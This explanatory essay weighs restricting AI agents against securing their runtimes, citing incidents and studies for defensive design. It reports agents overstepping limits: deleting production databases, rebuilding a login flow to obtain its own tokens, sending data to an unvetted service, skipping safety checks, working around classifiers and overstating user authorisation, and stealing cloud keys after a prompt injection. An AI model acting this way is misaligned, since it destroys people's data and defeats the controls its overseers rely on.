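# Restricting AI agents or securing their runtimes: the "same agent, safe runtime" debate

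## Agents, runtimes and the question in dispute

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. Companies use agents most often to write and maintain software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of 998,481 agent actions. Such agents edit code, run commands and sometimes change the live systems a business depends on, where one mistake can destroy data or expose secrets.

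Engineers can lower that risk in two broad ways. They can restrict the agent, for instance by using a weaker model or giving it fewer tools. Or they can leave the agent unchanged and put limits in its runtime, meaning everything that carries out the agent's actions and decides which take effect. The second approach is called "same agent, safe runtime".

### One step of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is a program that runs the model in a loop, and tools, which are operations the model can request by name, such as a web search or a shell command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call or a final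 message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness performs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This may happen hundreds of times before the model writes its final message, which ends the loop.

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, traces a single step through three layers of software. The model proposes `pytest -q`, a command that runs a project's tests. The harness checks the request against its policy and starts the command. The operating system runs it as an ordinary process with ordinary permissions. The model receives the result as a line of text (two tests failed, fourteen passed), and its next choice depends on that result. When an action concerns a remote service, such as a cloud provider, the service takes the operating system's place and applies its own permissions.

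Nothing on disk changes until the harness runs the tool. Between the model's proposal and its effect, software outside the model can refuse, alter or record the request, and every runtime control depends on that gap. The process is more complicated than the diagram suggests. In another example on the slides, one typed request leads to six separate shell processes. The harness handles each command as text, while the operating system handles the files and network connections that the command's programs open.

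The harness also affects how well the agent works. The UT Austin slides cite an experiment in which the software company LangChain kept the model fixed but rebuilt the harness, with better instructions and required checks before the agent could finish. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. Changing only the runtime can therefore still change the agent's performance.

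### A failing migration

Suppose a company runs an online shop and keeps its customers' orders in a production database, the live one behind the website. To change how the database stores e-mail addresses, its developers write a migration, a file of commands that alters a database's structure. The migration fails, and they ask an agent to find and fix the fault.

The agent needs the code, because the fault may lie in the migration or in the application that relies on the tables. It also needs to run the tests after each attempt, and it needs a copy of the data, because a migration that succeeds on an empty database can fail on real rows, for example if two customers share an address that the new structure requires to be unique. The shop benefits only once a person or a program runs the repaired migration on the production database.

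The possible harm grows as the task proceeds. A bad edit to a code file is easy to undo because developers keep earlier versions. The copy of the data holds customers' names and addresses, and a leak of those cannot be reversed. Connecting to the production database requires a credential (a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission), and anyone who obtains the credential can use it too. A wrong command on the live database can delete orders. Only a backup can restore them, and one made last night will not include orders placed this morning.

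Something close to this happened on 28 July 2026. According to *Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, a developer had given a Claude Opus 5 agent access to the production database of a personal project, and the agent was repairing the database's structure. It ran a planning command from Prisma, a widely used database toolkit, which replays old migrations in a scratch copy called a "shadow" database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article from Prisma, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting providers do not allow this, so the user has to supply an address. The agent supplied the address of the production database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

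Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, lists users, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries among the losses. The site was a hobby project, and most of its content was restored from backups and other sources. But no attacker was involved, and developers run the same command for planning. In the shop, the same mistake would have deleted all the orders.

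### What a general command line makes possible

Most coding agents have a shell tool, which accepts any command that a person could type into a terminal. In the tool definition that Bolin prints, the command is the only required field. An agent can use that field to search the code, run the tests, install a package, or query or delete a database. A tool that only ran the tests would be much safer, but it would be little help if the fault lay in an outdated library. Nobody knows in advance which commands a repair will need. This is why Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that coding agents are of limited use without access to files, a shell and the network.

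The freedom to improvise also makes the tool dangerous. Microsoft gives an example from its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes faults in cloud systems. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the picture and read back the text. This was a sensible way to solve the problem. The picture was a test image, but with a real one, the agent could have sent customer data to a company that nobody had vetted.

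An agent's credentials can extend what its commands can do. At PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental firms, a coding agent used a token that the company had created for managing web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the founder had not known the token also gave access to the cloud provider's whole interface, including the ability to delete stored data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request deleted the production database and its backups on the provider's storage, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Better database software would not have helped much because, as Madden concedes, no tool can stop a process that holds production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

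An outsider can exploit the same reach through prompt injection, which is text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. In the shop, the text could sit in a code library's documentation, or in the delivery notes of an order that the agent reads in the copied data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the weakness to the way language models work. A model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. The NCSC thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this completely. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents have to take some direction from what they read. Tool documentation is useful because it changes what the agent does next,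 so a rule against following any outside text would prevent much of the agent's ordinary work.

One common precaution is a sandbox, an isolated place to run code with limited access to files, the network and other processes. Its value depends on what engineers leave inside. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude generated, so an injected instruction could reach them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. The company later moved the credentials out. If the shop's sandbox contains the code and the tests but no production password, the agent can't use that password to log in, whether by mistake or because of an injected instruction.

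### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage the failure could do. For a single kind of failure with probability *p* and damage *d*, the expected damage is *p* × *d*. Most of the disagreement over agents is about which of the two factors to reduce.

An agent is more likely to cause a serious failure the more actions it takes. If each action had an independent chance *q* of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such failure in *n* actions would be 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for a thousand actions with *q* at one in ten thousand. Real failures are not independent, and an attacker can learn from each try. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injections, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.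 Training can lower these rates, but Christodorescu and colleagues stress that the resulting guarantee is statistical, because a model trained never to do something will refrain with a probability that varies with the input and the context.

Using a weaker model does not reliably lower *p* either. In Anthropic's experience, less capable models misread situations and make obvious errors more often, while more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions.

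Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most harm a failure could do, given what the agent can reach. An agent that holds only the copy of the shop's data can ruin or leak that copy, but one with an administrator's password to the live database can shut down the shop, however rarely it errs. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius grows as agents gain access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now grants that access routinely because its developers get more done with it.

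Averages can hide the rare, irreversible actions that matter here. In its study of agents in use, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, and that 80% of all actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. These estimates are rough because Claude classified the actions from a partial view of customers' systems. If the 0.8% figure is right, about 8,000 actions in the sample were irreversible.

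### Two answers

The first answer is to restrict the agent, so that it never attempts the steps it might get wrong. Cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations never to give an agent broad access, especially to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also insist on least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. In the shop, the agent might read the code, test against invented customer records and propose a corrected migration for an engineer to review and run. A stricter company could remove the agent's shell access or choose a model that refuses to work on databases.

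The second answer leaves the agent's model and tools as they are and limits the effects of its actions. Microsoft assumes that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, through an attack or its own error. The agent stays fully capable inside its working environment, but software beyond its reach controls what that environment can contact, what authority each operation carries and when a person must step in. Brooker (2026) calls the enclosing layer a box and gives the example of a refund agent. If the box permits one refund per order and never more than the purchase price, the company can calculate its maximum loss without knowing what an attacker might write. In the shop, the agent would keep its shell and its strong model and work in a sandbox on the copied data. For the last step, it would ask a separate service to apply the migration. That service would hold the password, take a backup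 first and reject any other command.

"Same agent, safe runtime" is the position that a company can use an agent safely without making it less capable, because limits that the agent cannot change will keep the damage from any failure tolerable. The model need not be trustworthy, but the limits must hold against an agent that is good at finding ways round them and still allow it to do worthwhile work. Anyone who doubts that both conditions hold has a reason to restrict the agent as well.

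Few practitioners hold either view in pure form, and where restriction ends and runtime control begins is debatable. The six agencies recommend isolation to contain failures. Microsoft uses narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and currently requires a person to approve every change its agent makes to production. They disagree about the final step of the migration. The agencies would entrust an agent only with low-risk, non-sensitive work, which excludes changing a live database of customers' orders, whereas Microsoft is building controls so that many more production changes like this can go ahead unsupervised.

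## What counts as restricting the agent

People who build agents disagree on what restricting an agent means. Microsoft uses the phrase for narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, all of which act outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues list limits on the agent's set of actions as system-level defences, alongside sandboxes. The definition below is a proposal that sorts limits by the part of the agent's loop they change.

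### Two mappings

At every step, an agent turns what it has seen into a proposed action, and the runtime turns that action into an effect. Write *h* for the history (the task, and everything the agent has done and read so far), *T* for the list of tools on offer, and *s* for the state of the files, databases and services around the agent. One step is then

*a* = *A*(*h*, *T*)

(*s*′, *o*) = *R*(*s*, *a*)

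*A* is the agent, meaning the model with its standing instructions, and *a* is the action it proposes. *R* is the runtime. It produces a new state *s*′ and an output *o*, which joins the history before the next step. (Models usually choose their words partly at random, so strictly speaking *A* gives each action a probability.)

Restricting the agent means narrowing *A* or shortening *T*. Securing the runtime means changing *R* while leaving *A* and *T* as they are. In the shop, training a model to refuse to delete tables changes *A*, taking away the shell shortens *T*, and having the database reject the deletion changes *R*. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the point between decision and action the agent-execution boundary. A monitor there can block or rewrite an action, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) explains that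 it can also escalate one.

The harness complicates the definition because it belongs partly to each mapping. It carries out or refuses the model's requests, which is part of *R*, but it also assembles the instructions and the tool list that the model reads. Changing the harness can matter even more than it did in LangChain's experiment. In *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 71.9% of its Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials in the Codex harness and 34.5% in Grok Build, both times without security restrictions. To keep the agent the same, a company therefore has to keep the model, its instructions, its tools and the way the harness presents them.

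### Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability is what the agent can work out and attempt with its model and tools. Authority is what the runtime allows the agent's actions to affect, and how. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without a person. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an example from finance. A language model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to write a valid order to a broker. Neither that ability nor the assigned role determines whether the order should go through.

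Each of these can fall while the other two stay the same. If the shop gives its agent a weaker model, the agent will find fewer faults, but a command to delete the orders table will do as much damage as before. If the shop keeps the strong model and gives it a read-only database account, the agent is just as skilled, but the same command fails. If an engineer has to approve every command, the agent has less autonomy but keeps the same model, tools and account.

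Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same separation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They take one request, for research on the economic effects of generative AI, and describe five ways of working on it with the same model, tools and environment. These range from a user who plans everything and calls on the agent for help to one who only observes. They add that an agent with only a calculator can run unattended, while one with many tools can stop to ask for feedback.

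ExxonMobil applies a similar distinction to agents in use. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a company system that finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts repair jobs. They rate its capability at level four of five but allow it only level-three autonomy, with a person supervising, because a bad repair job could corrupt other data. The company could limit the system to recommendations without reassessing its capability.

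How a company lowers an agent's autonomy determines which mapping it changes. If the harness holds each command until a person approves it, the company has changed *R*. If the company only uses the prompt to instruct the agent to ask first, it has changed *A*, and the agent might still run commands without asking.

Authority is easy to underestimate because it includes effects that the agent causes through other software. In the mailing-list thread *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), Alan Karp separates permission, which is what a program may invoke, from authority, which is what it can cause by doing so. If a program may call a service that updates a database, it has authority to change the database, even if it has no permission to access the database directly. The distinction goes back to Mark Miller's thesis, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes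 formal definitions. If the shop's coding agent has no database password but may add code to the repository, and an automatic system runs every new migration there, the agent has authority over the live database.

### Hard cases

The proposed definition sorts seven common limits as follows.

| Limit | What it changes | Side |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model | The quality of all the agent's choices | Restricts the agent |
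| Refusal training | Which actions the agent is willing to propose | Restricts the agent |
| An instruction in the prompt | Which actions the agent tends to propose | Restricts the agent |
| Removing the shell | The list of tools | Restricts the agent, though the harness can enforce it |
| A shell with the network cut | What happens to network requests | Secures the runtime |
| A read-only database credential | What happens to commands that write | Secures the runtime |
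| A credential broker | Who holds the password or token | Secures the runtime |

A company that rents a model does not fully control the first two. AI providers run safety classifiers, programs that judge the content of requests, alongside their models. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, Anthropic's service answered 29.9% of the requests to Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier is not part of the model, but the customer receives both as one service, so for the customer this limit belongs to *A*.

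An instruction in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour without making any action impossible. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a 278-word file of rules, placed where coding agents would read it, with a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a mock web service. The file clearly affected one agent, Codex, whose score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it followed a rule about duplicate requests that conflicted with the tasks. With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three without the file and two with it, and the gate blocked them all. With no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules on these requests without the gate, so the experiment cannot show how well the rules alone would have prevented them.

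Removing the shell is the least clear case. It reduces what the agent can attempt, but the harness can enforce it by refusing requests for unlisted tools, whatever the model proposes. Microsoft does something like this when it loads different tools for users based on their roles. Blocking a tool does not always prevent the agent from achieving the same effect another way. Microsoft recently closed a gap that let its agent perform a blocked action through a different tool. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, points out a similar weakness in permission rules. If an agent may run code it has written, that code can read a forbidden folder or contact any address, whatever the rules for the agent's other tools.

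Cutting the network while keeping the shell changes only *R*. The agent can still propose a download, but it will fail. It is less clear that only *R* changes when the agent needs the network to learn something. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), access to information constrains an agent in practice as much as the range of its actions does. An agent that cannot read a library's documentation has a poorer history to work from and will make worse proposals, even though the model is unchanged. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) expect users to quickly disable a sandbox without network access so they can get their work done.

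A read-only credential is a runtime limit because the database rejects any write the agent attempts. It is also a standard form of least privilege, so people on both sides of the debate can recommend it. Anthropic says that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. In the shop, such an agent could diagnose the failed migration but not repair it, and it could still leak the data it reads.

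A credential broker works outside the sandbox, adding the password or token to approved requests. It need not stop the agent from doing anything useful. The agent can still push the same code to the same repository, but it cannot copy the token and use it elsewhere. Of the seven limits, this one is the closest to "same agent, safe runtime".

### Is the choice a false one?

A sceptic can object that this sorting doesn't matter, because only the effects an agent can bring about count, and both options can allow the same effects. For example, the shop can prevent uploads of customer data by removing every tool that reaches the network, or by keeping the tools and blocking the traffic.

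Research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, gives the objection some support. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes shields, programs that keep a learning agent within a safety rule. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, much like a shorter *T*. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, which changes *R*. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) notes that engineers can build the post-posed version by picking one of the actions the preemptive version would have offered.

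The sceptic is right that the label alone guarantees nothing. However, the shields work because someone can list the safe actions in each situation, and nobody can do that for every command a shell accepts. Limits that let an agent cause the same effects also differ in other ways. The comparison below is an inference from how the limits work, illustrated with incidents and test results.

Some limits fail when the model errs. Microsoft had told its agent to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. Once, the logging service failed after the agent had finished only three. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. The instruction didn't prevent this because it relied on the agent's judgement, which was what had failed. A runtime that required all five results would have stopped the command. Removing the shutdown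 tool would have stopped it too, but would also have kept the agent from shutting down machines when it should.

Limits also differ in whether the agent can alter them, even when they are placed in the runtime. Microsoft's early design kept the harness on a file system that the agent could read. When its token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired, the agent studied the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can exempt individual commands from it, so an injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command run without protection. The original version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, and no component could grant exceptions.

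AI Engineer (2026), reporting from its own conference, proposes as a practical test that a control should keep working when a company replaces the model or the harness. Replacing the model removes its refusal training, and replacing the harness may remove a shortened tool list, but a read-only database account keeps working after both changes.

The two options differ most in how freely the agent can experiment. The shop's agent can learn that the migration fails by using a tool that only runs the tests. If it has a shell in a sandbox, it can also create two customers with the same address, watch the migration fail on them and try several repairs on disposable copies. Davidovich and colleagues found that agents can make good use of this freedom. Under their strictest security policy, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked for 32 tasks that could still be solved in other ways. Agents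 succeeded in 54.5% of their attempts at these tasks, down from 70.3% without restrictions. For another seven tasks, the policy ruled out every solution, so the runtime limit blocked agents as completely as taking away a tool would.

### The same agent after a refusal

A runtime limit leaves *A* unchanged but can change the agent's behaviour. When the runtime blocks an action, the agent receives an error instead of a result. The error becomes part of *h*, so the agent may choose differently. "Same agent" can therefore mean the same model, instructions and tools, but not the same sequence of actions or success rate.

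Davidovich and colleagues tested this situation by holding twelve pairings of a model with a harness fixed and changing only the environment's security policy, without telling the agents. The strictest policy allowed connections only to approved addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Every pairing's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points. On the solvable tasks, agents stopped early in only 2.7% of runs, up from 2.4%. Many kept trying, and runs that met the network block averaged 10.5 refused connections. Others rebuilt the missing tools from source code or looked for substitute data.

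The runtime's messages also affect the agent's next choice. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared refusals with and without feedback. Across five models, feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks the requests a coding agent's tools make to the operating system, likewise adds a note about refusals to the output that the model reads. Although this note comes from the runtime, it works much like an instruction in the prompt.

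Models respond to these messages differently. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) examined what happens when a search tool refuses questions that its documents cannot answer. For three models, the refusal raised their rate of declining to answer from 24.4% to 83.7%, while a prompt instruction alone raised it only to 32.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern, declining 17.3% of the time with the prompt and 3.2% with the refusal. If a company changes models, the same runtime message may therefore have a different influence, even though the runtime still blocks the action.

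When the runtime refuses an action, the agent usually has to find another way to finish the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that all but one of the enforcement systems it covers only block the action, log it or abort the task. The exception replaces the offending call with a permitted one, but no system plans a safe route to the goal. This gives a company a reason to keep a strong model, though an agent that is good at replanning can also find a gap in the runtime.

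Leaving an agent unchanged can make it perform worse in a safe runtime. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents trained with a shield and agents given one only after training. Agents trained with the shield learned strategies suited to it. The others could learn strategies that conflicted with it, so its interventions could hurt their performance more. A company might likewise train a coding agent inside its safe runtime. That would change *A* without necessarily narrowing it, so it would not count as keeping the same agent or, in itself, as restricting it.

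Shajari points out that a genuine test result may no longer apply once the agent has changed. A new runtime raises a similar problem even if the agent stays the same. Davidovich and colleagues conclude that scores from an unrestricted environment do not predict how an agent will perform under an enforced policy.

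## The case for keeping the agent capable and controlling its surroundings

Every pairing of model and harness that Davidovich and colleagues tested finished fewer tasks under the strictest security policy, so a company that encloses a strong agent loses some of the work it could have done. The argument for accepting that loss has four premises and a conclusion. No single source presents them in this order, but Microsoft and Anthropic supply most of the reasoning.

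1. Useful software work needs an agent with broad capability.
2. Every model will sometimes act wrongly, through its own error or because someone has misled it.
3. Training and instructions make wrong actions rarer but do not rule them out.
4. A limit that the agent cannot reach or change holds whatever caused the wrong action.
5. Therefore a company should put its limits outside the agent's reach and leave the agent whole.

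The conclusion combines two recommendations that need different justifications. A company has good reason to put limits in the runtime if models are unreliable and limits outside the model are firm. Leaving the agent's capabilities unrestricted is justified only if those capabilities are also worth having and the outside limits are tight enough by themselves.

### What a restricted agent loses

The failing migration gives one reason to want broad capability, since nobody knows beforehand which commands the repair will need. Two recent models allow a more controlled comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology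 and cybersecurity. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Losing five points may be justified if it keeps a dangerous skill from criminals, but the loss falls outside the field that the safeguards target. Anthropic also expects to keep blocking some harmless requests while it improves its classifiers. paddo notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, which takes over when the safeguards withhold the stronger one. A company that chooses a weaker model for safety may therefore get an agent that attackers can mislead more easily.

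Strong models can also do work that weaker ones cannot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions a tester who completed a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which would have taken an engineering team weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits those models with helping the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". These vendor launch examples concern a model's ability. Neither shows that the agent needed wide authority over live systems, because an agent can rewrite a large body of code entirely in a copy.

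The need for capability also varies with the job. If the shop only wants a weekly count of failed payments, a small model with one read-only query tool is enough, and the shop loses little by restricting it. The premise holds for open-ended work such as repairing the migration, where the agent has to find out what is wrong before anyone can know which tools it needs.

### A year of Azure SRE Agent

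In August 2026 Microsoft published an account by the engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of a year running Azure SRE Agent in production. In the headline they advise readers to stop restricting the agent and restrict its environment instead, but in the text they call restriction "only half the answer", and Microsoft keeps its narrow permissions and approvals. They object that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time.

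Four incidents led the company to redesign the product, and none of them involved an attacker.

In an early test, the agent's token expired, so it rebuilt GitHub's login procedure to submit a code change. In doing so, it replaced the credential the system had issued with one it had acquired itself. This supports the fourth premise's condition that a limit must be out of the agent's reach. In Microsoft's view, a better check inside the harness would not have helped, because an agent that can inspect a check can also modify it, kill it or find a way round it.

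The agent sent a screenshot to an outside text-reading service even though the prompt had told it not to. This is evidence that an instruction alone may not stop an agent from doing something the network allows. The improvisation also illustrates the first premise.

In another case, the agent found a credential during an investigation of a customer's code repository, where somebody had left it. The agent repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. This supports the premise that every model will sometimes act wrongly, in this case while taking a precaution. The copying was itself harmful because it put the secret in a report and a memory store, which nobody's procedure for replacing exposed passwords covered. A credential broker would not have prevented this, because the secret reached the agent as ordinary text in a file. Microsoft is piloting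 a filter that removes secrets it recognises before the model reads them.

The agent's shutdown of a virtual machine after three of five safety checks is also evidence of fallibility, but it exposes a gap in the argument. The agent was authorized to shut machines down and did so through a valid path. It stole no token and sent no data out, so a sandbox, a network filter and a credential broker would all have allowed the command. A limit outside the agent's reach can work as designed and still permit a harmful action if nobody has specified what makes that action harmful. Microsoft is building a guard that evaluates the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and describes the guard as the least settled part of its design.

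The account comes from the company that sells the product. It shows that capable agents fail in these ways in ordinary use. But it doesn't report how many runs succeeded, or the failure rates before and after the redesign, so readers can't tell how often agents fail or how much the new runtime has helped.

While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rarely starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. The model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 cases in a million completions.

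### What training and instructions can change

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code. The prompt came ready to paste in an ordinary-looking e-mail asking for help. Most of it read like routine setup, but it included an instruction to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their access keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

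The model's defences look for text that conflicts with what the user wants. Here the user had pasted in the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. All 25 runs used one prompt written to deceive, so the result does not estimate how often Claude obeys malicious prompts in general. But it shows that a model can resist most injected text and still be almost defenceless against a request that comes through its own user. Staff then widened the problem by sharing the working prompt in the company's Slack workspace, which some internal agents read, though they added a marker phrase to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

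The success rates of attacks that inject text through outside content have fallen quickly. The table lists the Opus 4.7 figures alongside results from VentureBeat and two articles from The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm that builds attack benchmarks.

| Claude model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
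|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, agent attacks | About 0.1% after 1 attempt, 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
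| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |

Later models have continued this improvement. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections, which arrive through content the agent reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes.

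However, the setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely fails when attacked directly through chat, but fails more often when the attack comes through tools and outside content, which is how it would reach the shop's agent.

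New releases also do not always resist prompt injection better than earlier ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found in the same document that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. It also found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

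The third premise therefore holds, though "only tendencies" understates what training has achieved. The premise also applies to some runtime controls, even though they sit outside the model. A classifier that judges each command, for example, has an error rate too. The firm limits in the argument are fixed rules, such as a network filter that refuses every address not on a list.

### Limits that hold whatever the cause

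A network filter would have stopped the phishing attack without anyone recognising it as phishing. The attack had to send the keys to an unapproved address, and the filter would have refused that connection whether the instruction came from a criminal, a poisoned web page or the model. If the key file had been outside the sandbox, Claude could not have read it. Microsoft likewise says that once commands reach the operating system, there is no difference between one the model made up and one an attacker planted.

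Runtime limits have an advantage over training because their designer can start from the effects that must not happen, while training has to anticipate each way a model might go wrong. For example, a shop can give its agent a database account that cannot delete tables, even if it has no theory of why the agent might delete the orders table.

But the premise holds only if the limit is correct and actually in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Likewise, the shop's database account protects the orders only if somebody has set its permissions correctly and the agent has no other route to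 the data.

### Safety as a runtime contract

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, generalize the argument by treating safety as a contract that the harness enforces through two kinds of control. Preventive controls, such as sandboxes and permission gates, stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Evidential controls keep a task from being accepted as finished until the record contains proof that it was done properly.

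The thesis rests on five mismatches between what training provides and what an acting agent needs. First, training optimises a learned approximation of human preferences, and a model can exploit the difference unnoticed, whereas a breach of a fixed rule is visible. Second, training uses a finite set of examples (161,000 comparisons in one well-known dataset), but agents in use meet requests that no dataset covers. Third, a model's account of its own work can be false, so a company needs a log of what happened. Fourth, output can look right and be wrong. In one study cited for this point, 7.8% of plausible patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, failed the developers' own tests. Fifth, training is a single layer of defence, so an attacker who gets past it meets no other.

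Ng and colleagues believe that no amount of scaling the model can close these gaps. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Much of it comes from older systems, including attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted about a day in 2016. Newer models have narrowed at least some of the gaps. Injection rates have dropped, and Anthropic finds Mythos 5.1 less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. The argument for several layers should hold up better as models improve, since it would apply to any component that can fail.

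The evidential half is the paper's more original contribution. An event in the log counts as hard evidence for a claim if a deterministic program can accept or reject the claim by checking the event against outside records, without relying on the model's word. To protect the log, the harness gives each event *e*ᵢ a hash, a short code computed from its contents and from the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

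Altering an event also invalidates every later hash. In the shop, the agent's message that the migration works would be soft evidence. If the harness reran the tests itself and counted the rows in the copied orders table before and after the migration, the results would be hard evidence. Those results would not restore a table that the agent had deleted from the live database, and Ng and colleagues accept that destructive actions also need a preventive gate. A bad test can also give a wrong result, however carefully the harness records it.

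Few products require this kind of proof. Of twelve public agent systems and harnesses reviewed in the paper, eleven capture tool output, but only two document a gate that checks such evidence before accepting finished work. One of those is a benchmark harness rather than a product.

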